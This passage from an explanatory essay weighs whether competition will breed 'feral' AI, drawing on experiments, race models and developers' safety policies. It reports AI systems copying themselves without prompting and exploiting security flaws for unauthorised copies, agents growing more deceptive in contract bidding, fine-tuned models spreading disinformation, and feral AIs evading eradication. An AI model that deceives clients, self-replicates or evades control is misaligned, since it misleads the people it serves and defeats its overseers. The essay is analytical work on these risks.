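In April 2026, the biologists Viktor Müller and Eörs Szathmáry and the AI researcher Luc Steels addressed this question in the *Proceedings of the National Academy of Sciences* (PNAS). Their abstract, reproduced in The Living Library's *Evolvable AI*, distinguishes *breeder scenarios*, in which people set the selection criteria and control reproduction, from *ecosystem scenarios*, in which selection arises in an open environment. Tierra, a contained digital world in which programs copy themselves and compete for memory and processing time, is a long-standing example of an ecosystem scenario. It has produced parasites, and parasites of those parasites, without anyone selecting for them.

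Müller, Steels and Szathmáry argue that some current methods are moving towards an ecosystem. For instance, the Darwin Gödel Machine repeatedly picks a coding agent from an archive, has a language model rewrite it, and tests the result. Boudry replies in *Are the Brooms Multiplying Yet?* that this is still breeding, because people chose the coding tests that largely determine which agents produce offspring.

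They also object that nobody is in charge of the breeding. Anyone can copy and modify a model whose trained parameters are public. A developer may select for docility, but platforms may then select for engagement, and criminals for skill at attack. Boudry answers that selection by many people is still breeding. Thousands of people with no common plan produced the dog breeds and medieval crop varieties, and such varied tastes make AIs less likely to converge on one selfish type. If a company makes an AI addictive, the harm comes from people's desire for profit, as with cigarettes.

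Another objection is that breeding cows for milk does not help them escape, whereas breeding AIs for intelligence narrows the gap in intelligence that lets humans control other species. Boudry points to chess programs, which far surpass grandmasters and are no harder to control. He had already warned in *What Does AI Want?* against projecting the outlook of evolved creatures onto digital systems. The chess example supports his claim that ability does not bring a desire to dominate, but it is weaker evidence about whether people could control a system that had such a desire, because a chess program can act only on the board.

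Both sides agree that feral AIs would be hard to eradicate. Any attempt that missed some of them would favour those best able to evade it, just as antibiotics favour resistant bacteria. Boudry thinks some AIs will probably go feral eventually, through accident or malice. He expects obedient AIs to hunt the feral ones in a lasting contest, like the one between antivirus software and computer viruses. He considers human extinction very unlikely.

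In July, Boudry argued in a PNAS letter, "Domesticated, not feral", that the April paper overstated how close the danger was. In *Reply to Boudry*, Müller, Steels and Szathmáry (2026) argue for precaution, saying that governments should plan for the worst outcome experts consider possible when the possible outcomes include the collapse of society. This is a rule for acting under uncertainty and does not show that the danger is near.

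Their more specific points are stronger. People can judge a complex AI only by its behaviour, so they may miss a rare but catastrophic fault. If a fault appears once in a million uses, ten thousand tests have only about a 1% chance of revealing it. AI systems have also already copied themselves without explicit prompting, and have exploited security flaws to make unauthorised copies. Müller and colleagues acknowledge that this ability did not come from evolution. But it removes a practical barrier to the ecosystem scenario and weakens the comparison with livestock, because domestication depends on human control of reproduction.

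The boundary between the two scenarios is also hard to apply in practice. Rana and Singh (2026), in *Evolvable AI needs operational risk thresholds*, propose assessing whether a system can create new copies, vary, face selection, act on the outside world, and pass on changes to its prompts, memory or code. They count benchmarks, user engagement and market performance as selection pressures, along with survival and evasion. They would require developers of high-impact agents to keep records of each agent's lineage. According to the HUN-REN Centre for Ecological Research, the April authors go further and want absolute central human control over AI reproduction. Such control would stop AIs from going feral, but the people in control could still select for harmful traits.

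### Who sets the criterion

Choosing which systems to copy is different from choosing what makes a system succeed. A dairy farmer decides which cows to breed, but which farms survive depends partly on the price of milk. If calm, long-lived cows give less milk, a farmer who prefers them may go out of business. The remaining herds will then suit the market better than they suit the farmers. This can happen even though farmers choose deliberately which cows to breed, and it doesn't require the cows to become vicious.

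Competition can likewise keep an AI developer from choosing the AI it would prefer, even if the developer controls every act of copying. Boudry and Friederich give good reasons to think that AIs will not become power-hungry merely because companies compete, but this constraint on developers would remain. Boudry points out that the motives are human, but a person can act deliberately and still have no good alternative. Having many breeders does not guarantee variety either, if all of them need to cut costs or defeat a rival.

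A developer's freedom depends on its customers, regulators and competitors. Buyers who want reliable AIs give developers a commercial reason to make them. Boudry cites the writer Will Rinehart, who argues that competition to release models has also encouraged better alignment tools (methods for making AIs behave as intended) and that models now do better on alignment tests. That is evidence against a simple decline in standards, although a model that deceived its evaluators could also score well.

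Leaders have less freedom to choose in war. Hendrycks imagines leaders who see a 10% chance of losing control if they give autonomous weapons more power, but are certain to lose the war if they refuse. Even if the weapons guaranteed victory, the gamble would make sense only to a leader who considered losing control less than ten times as bad as defeat. Someone who feared that losing control would lead to human extinction should refuse, but leaders who see defeat as the end of their nation may not.

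Hendrycks therefore goes too far in treating competitive breeding as equivalent to natural selection. Legislators, buyers and rivals can still change which AI systems succeed, but if they don't, a breeder's nominal control does little to protect human values.

### Value erosion with obedient AIs

Value erosion could continue even if Boudry is right about domestication. Dafoe's argument requires only that competition forces people to give up something they value, not that AIs become selfish or disobedient.

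In a section on value erosion, Hendrycks gives several examples in which AIs do exactly what people ask. People could become unable to manage without helpful AIs, and a faster pace of events could force competitors to hand more of their important decisions to AIs. AIs built for persuasion could weaken people's shared sense of what is true. Artificial companions that never require compromise could make human relationships seem less appealing.

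These harms do not all come from competition. Someone who prefers an artificial companion may be choosing what they like, as Ford's customers did when they declined seat belts. Competitive pressure plays a part when a company would rather not encourage dependence but loses users to a rival that does. Boudry's comparison with cigarettes is consistent with this, since he accepts that companies may breed AIs for profitable but harmful traits.

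Hendrycks also describes a more extreme outcome, *fitness convergence*, in which AIs that can edit their own values give up every value except spreading, and so become much like Carlsmith's locusts. This could happen only if AIs changed and multiplied without human approval, as in the ecosystem scenario.

Obedient AIs would make value erosion easier to reverse, because they would not resist a new law and their owners could retrain them to comply with it. But obedience would also remove a restraint on the owners. Workers and soldiers sometimes refuse orders they find wrong, which limits what a firm or government can do to get ahead, whereas a fully obedient AI would carry out those orders.

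## What experiments, models and developers' conduct show

People debating whether AI systems evolve like wild animals or like livestock have relied heavily on comparisons with dogs, cows and web browsers. Researchers have also begun to put AI agents under competitive pressure and record what changes. Some experiments test selection, in which successful agents replace less successful ones. Others test adaptation, in which the same agent changes its behaviour to win, as competitors do in a race to the bottom.

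### Selection among language-model agents

In *LLM Evolution in a Simple Simulated Market*, Pilgrim, Krupenye and colleagues (2026) ran markets of 20 agents for 25 rounds. All the agents used the language model Claude Sonnet 4.6 and differed only in their system prompts, the standing instructions a model receives before any question. Each agent started with 1,000 units of currency and went bankrupt if its balance fell below zero. In each round, all the agents got the same problem, such as (60494 × 65125) − (15306 × 43936), and earned 100 units for submitting any answer. A new agent replaced each bankrupt one, using a reworded copy of a prompt from one of the five most profitable survivors.

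One market charged agents 500 units for each wrong answer but nothing for length. The other charged one unit for each token they wrote (a word or part of a word) but nothing for mistakes. At first-round performance, the average agent would have lost about 210 units a round in either market, so neither could support the starting population for long. The agents did not know the rules and had no memory or feedback, so they could not plan a strategy. The model that reworded the prompts did not know the rules either.

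Over ten runs, average accuracy rose from 37% to 94% in the market that fined mistakes. In the market that charged for length, answers shrank from 309 tokens to 160 and accuracy fell from 37% to 10%, although the rules didn't penalise correct answers. Length and accuracy are correlated because a model gets more sums right when it writes out its working, so selection for shorter answers also lowered accuracy. Prompts such as "You are a silent calculator" saved money but made the model much less accurate.

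Rewording might push prompts in a particular direction even if success doesn't affect which ones get copied. To check for this, Pilgrim and colleagues ran a third condition with no payments, removing two agents at random each round and copying prompts at random. Accuracy rose from 38% to 67%. With only ten runs, this change was not statistically significant, but about half of the improvement in the first market might have happened without selection. An upward change cannot explain why accuracy collapsed in the second market. In eight of that market's ten runs, all the final agents also descended from a single founder, which never happened in the condition without selection.

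This is good evidence that competition can remove something useful even when no agent is selfish and no person wants the loss. It is also a small example of the dairy farmer's problem, because people wrote rules that rewarded the wrong thing. The remedy is easy to see here, since buyers who checked the sums would stop paying for wrong ones. Pilgrim and colleagues expect poor performers to do worse where customers verify the work, and worry more about fields where customers can't or don't.

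The experiment used one model and one kind of task, and the agents never traded or communicated. Pilgrim and colleagues chose arithmetic because they already knew that length and accuracy go together in it. The experiment doesn't show how many of the things people value have a similar link to cost.

Selection can also spread cooperation. In 2024, Vallinder and Hughes had agents play a donor game, in which a player can give something up so that another gains more. In each of ten generations, the more successful half survived and gave advice to the newcomers. According to Pilgrim and colleagues' summary, cooperation rose among agents built on Claude 3.5 Sonnet, fell among those built on GPT-4o, and did not reliably increase with Gemini 1.5. This gives some support to Millidge's hope that competition favours kindness, but only for certain models, all of them now old. The study had no condition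 without selection, so the way agents passed on advice may account for part of the change.

### Agents that learn to win

A company can retrain its model on whatever sells instead of waiting for unsuccessful agents to go bankrupt. In *Moloch's Bargain*, El and Zou (2025) tested this kind of retraining on two small models, Qwen3-8B and Llama-3.1-8B. The models wrote sales pitches for real products, campaign statements for real candidates and social media posts about real news stories. Another language model played twenty simulated people who compared two versions of each message, and El and Zou trained the writing model on the version that most of them preferred. In a variant, they also trained it to predict what the simulated people thought of both versions.

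The table shows the results for that variant. A win rate of 50% would mean training made no difference to the audience's choice. The last column shows the share of messages that an automated checker flagged for misrepresentation (in sales) or disinformation (in the other two tasks).

| Task | Model | Win rate against its untrained version | Flagged messages, before and after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sales | Qwen | 50.5% | 0.9% → 1.3% |
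| Sales | Llama | 55.9% | 2.3% → 2.6% |
| Elections | Qwen | 53.0% | 5.7% → 7.2% |
| Elections | Llama | 54.9% | 5.1% → 6.4% |
| Social media | Qwen | 57.5% | 1.7% → 4.8% |
| Social media | Llama | 52.4% | 7.8% → 5.5% |

El and Zou's headline figures are 6.3% more sales with 14.0% more deceptive marketing, 4.9% more votes with 22.3% more disinformation, and 7.5% more engagement with 188.6% more disinformation. In the sales and election pairs, the two figures come from different models or training methods. The 14.0% is a relative increase, from 2.3 to 2.6 deceptive messages in a hundred. Qwen's disinformation on social media nearly tripled, which is a serious change, but Llama's fell under the same training. Populist rhetoric and encouragement of harmful behaviour rose in both models.

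Human readers preferred the trained Llama's product descriptions in 520 of 925 comparisons, so the gain in persuasiveness extended beyond the simulated audience. But one trained model advertised a watch case as silicone, although the product description it was given never mentioned silicone. A real seller might have to refund the buyer, whereas the simulation had no returns, bad reviews or fines. Both training methods also used the messages that the audience preferred, so some of the change might come from retraining a model on its own writing, regardless of the audience's preferences.

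In *Evolving Deception*, Ying, Dai and colleagues (2026) had pairs of agents bid for contracts in 50 invented scenarios. Each agent had a private profile of its true abilities and costs, and the client chose a winner from the bidders' statements alone. After a bidding session, an agent reviewed what had happened and rewrote its own instructions. An auditing model with access to the profiles counted the false claims.

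When the instructions did not mention deception, the six models won between 2% and 10% of contracts before the revision and between 20% and 48% afterwards. They also became more deceptive, although deception was already very common. Between 84% and 94% of sessions contained at least one falsehood before any revision, and between 90% and 98% did so afterwards. The increase is clearer in the share of an agent's turns that contained deception, which rose for all six models, for example from 64% to 78% for GPT-5. Competition thus increased the models' deception, but the experiment gives little evidence that competition caused it in the first place.

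Ying and colleagues also varied the guidance that agents received when revising their strategies. Gemini and Qwen ended up deceiving in 82% of their turns with neutral guidance and about 40% with guidance to be truthful, under which Gemini still won every contract. Yet Gemini and Kimi made more distinct false claims per session under the honesty guidance than under neutral guidance, about 5.3 against 3.7. Since these agents were still making false claims, their results are poor evidence of how honesty affects an agent's chances of winning. Strategies revised for deception transferred better to nine new scenarios, where Qwen won every contract with a deceptive strategy and 67% with an honesty-guided one.

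Ying and colleagues call deception an "evolutionarily stable strategy", meaning one that no rare alternative can displace once it is common. The experiment cannot establish this, because the "evolution" was a single revision by each agent. No population of agents reproduced, and the researchers did not test whether honest newcomers could spread among deceivers. They acknowledge that their arena may not capture long-term reputation, which in real markets hurts bidders who promise more than they can deliver.

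People can behave similarly in a race. In *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026), pairs of participants repeatedly chose between safe and unsafe development without knowing when the race would end. Their choices seemed to depend on early habits, the opponent's behaviour and the fear of falling behind. The researchers had preregistered a different prediction, about the effect of the level of risk, which the data did not support. The finding about falling behind therefore needs confirming in a new experiment.

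### Models of a race between developers

Developers of advanced AI compete for an enormous prize, and a catastrophe would also harm those who lose the race. *The AGI Race and Existential Risk* (Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn, 2026) models a race to artificial general intelligence (AGI), AI that can match or exceed humans at a wide range of cognitive tasks. Each firm divides limited resources between speed, which improves its chance of being first, and safety, which makes catastrophe less likely but delays AGI's arrival. In the model, when the same total resources are spread over more firms, each firm puts a larger share into speed, and the risk of catastrophe rises.

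The model also has a critical number of firms above which they keep racing even though each expects AGI to leave it worse off. Dziuda explains in UChicago News' *Competition may push AI firms to favor speed over safety* that a catastrophe would hit a firm whether or not it joined the race, so it may as well try to win.

A hypothetical example shows how racing can be rational. Suppose five firms have equal chances of winning, and AGI carries a 5% risk of catastrophe. Each firm values winning at 10, losing at 0 and catastrophe at −100. A firm that races can expect 0.95 × 0.2 × 10 − 0.05 × 100 = −3.1. If it drops out and the risk falls only to 4.5%, it can expect −4.5. Every firm therefore keeps racing, although all five would prefer that nobody built AGI, which would give each firm 0.

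The critical number also affects which policies work. Giving each firm more resources always brings AGI sooner. When there are few firms, it can also make AGI safer, because they spend some of the extra resources on safety, so a cap on computing power could increase the risk. When there are many firms, more resources increase the risk. Mergers, a cautious public project, and mechanisms that let a firm commit itself to caution also help in some circumstances. If the commitment is credible, rivals should slow down too.

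Gan (2026), in *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*, is less hopeful about restraint by one firm. Gan models the takeoff period from AI that automates machine-learning engineering to AI that surpasses human scientists in every field. In the model, three racing labs get through this period in 18 months, with a 75% chance of catastrophe. A common rule on how much computing power goes into capability research would extend the period to 69 months and cut the chance of catastrophe to about 4%. If only one lab follows the rule, its rivals slow down only partly, and their response depends on how the prize is structured.

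The 18 months and the 75% are inputs that Gan took from a worked example by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group. Gan then set the strength of the contest so that labs would choose to race at that speed. No setting makes the model fit for takeoff periods shorter than about 13 months. The model is more useful for comparing two causes of racing: the contest for the prize, and the fact that each lab bears only part of the danger it adds. Removing the contest first closes more than 90% of the gap in catastrophe risk between racing and the common rule. In the low-risk case, where the chance of catastrophe at full speed is 25%, it closes 69%. The contest accounts for less of the gap if the other cause is removed first. Averaged over both orders, its share is 65% in the high-risk case and 44% in the low-risk case.

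Both causes would disappear if every lab published its capability findings immediately, because no lab could then get ahead and each would bear all the danger its research added. In Gan's model, labs then slow to the coordinated pace even with no limit on their speed. But real labs publish late and keep some research private, and foreign rivals can read what they publish.

Models with other assumptions are more favorable to competition. *Market Incentives for AI Safety Investment* (2026) considers firms that build products on a developer's AI model. These firms bear costs when the model is unsafe, so they will pay more for a safer one, and competition among them generally raises the developer's investment in safety. Because this competition is among the developer's customers, the result doesn't rule out a dangerous race between developers. *AI Safety and Competition* (Choi, Jeon and Menicucci,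 2026) finds that the advantage of being first can make firms deploy AI too early, but that firms may also hold back to learn from their rivals' experiments.

Two profit-seeking firms competing to develop AI may slow down without government intervention. *Cooperating against Catastrophe* (2026) models such a race, in which safety knowledge advances at a fixed rate and each firm chooses its speed. In this model, firms that are level with each other both pause if their AI is only moderately ahead of what is safe, but they race if it is too far ahead, when the danger is greatest.

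The models' results differ mainly because of different assumptions about who bears the losses from unsafe AI and whether a rival's caution is worth copying. The Chicago model assumes a trade-off between speed and safety, so it cannot show how strong that trade-off is in practice. If safety work also produces a better AI model, as Dafoe accepts it sometimes does, competition does less damage.

### Developers' rules about their rivals

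Some AI developers' safety policies allow for changes in response to rivals' behaviour. In *Updating our Preparedness Framework*, published in April 2025, OpenAI said it might adjust its requirements if another developer released a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. It would first confirm that the risks had changed, publicly acknowledge the adjustment and judge that it did not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm. It would also keep its own safeguards at a more protective level. In May 2026, OpenAI (2026) said the framework was still the foundation of its approach to the most serious risks, but that statement does not establish whether this clause is unchanged.

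GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* recounts that Anthropic's original Responsible Scaling Policy committed the company to pause development and deployment if it could not put adequate protections in place before its models reached the next level of capability. Anthropic replaced that policy in February 2026. According to Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development*, one executive said unilateral commitments made no sense "if competitors are blazing ahead".

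The July 2026 version of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) separates what the company plans to do regardless of its rivals from stricter recommendations for the whole industry. Anthropic will not commit to following the recommendations on its own, but it has made some commitments that apply when it is confident that other relevant developers are doing the same. It argues that if a careful developer paused while others continued, the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace. Anthropic says this had not yet happened, so it gave up its unconditional promise in anticipation of pressure.

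These clauses are the clearest real-world sign of a race to the bottom in AI safety, though both companies keep a minimum standard. They are weaker evidence of what caused the change, because a company that wanted more freedom for other reasons could also blame its rivals, much as Facebook cited Chinese competitors when it faced a break-up. The clauses also don't show that selection is occurring. Anthropic still publishes the stricter standard and recommends it to everyone, as we would expect if it had lowered a standard it still believes in.

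The policies also cover only precautions against catastrophe during a few years of rapid progress. Whether competition would eventually eliminate leisure, political freedom or conscious life depends on which of them remain a competitive disadvantage over much longer periods, and on whether people can change the rules before then. A developer's choices in 2026 are poor evidence about either question. If the race ended with a secure winner or a binding agreement, the safety margins could return.

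Assadi's condition of strong coordination would require developers or governments to bind one another, and a recent attempt fell well short. On September 29, 2026, OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, xAI and Nvidia signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026) describes a one-page pact with four layers of safety checks, including reviews by outside evaluators and supervision by independent boards. President Trump called it "morally binding", while Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called it only "a start".

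The accord shows that fierce rivals can agree on a common text, but it has no penalties and does not limit how fast they develop AI. Gan argues that audits might lower the risk by encouraging safety work, but would not reduce what each lab gains from speeding up. In Gan's model, forcing every lab to devote a quarter of its computing power to safety research lowers the chance of catastrophe only from 75% to about 54%.
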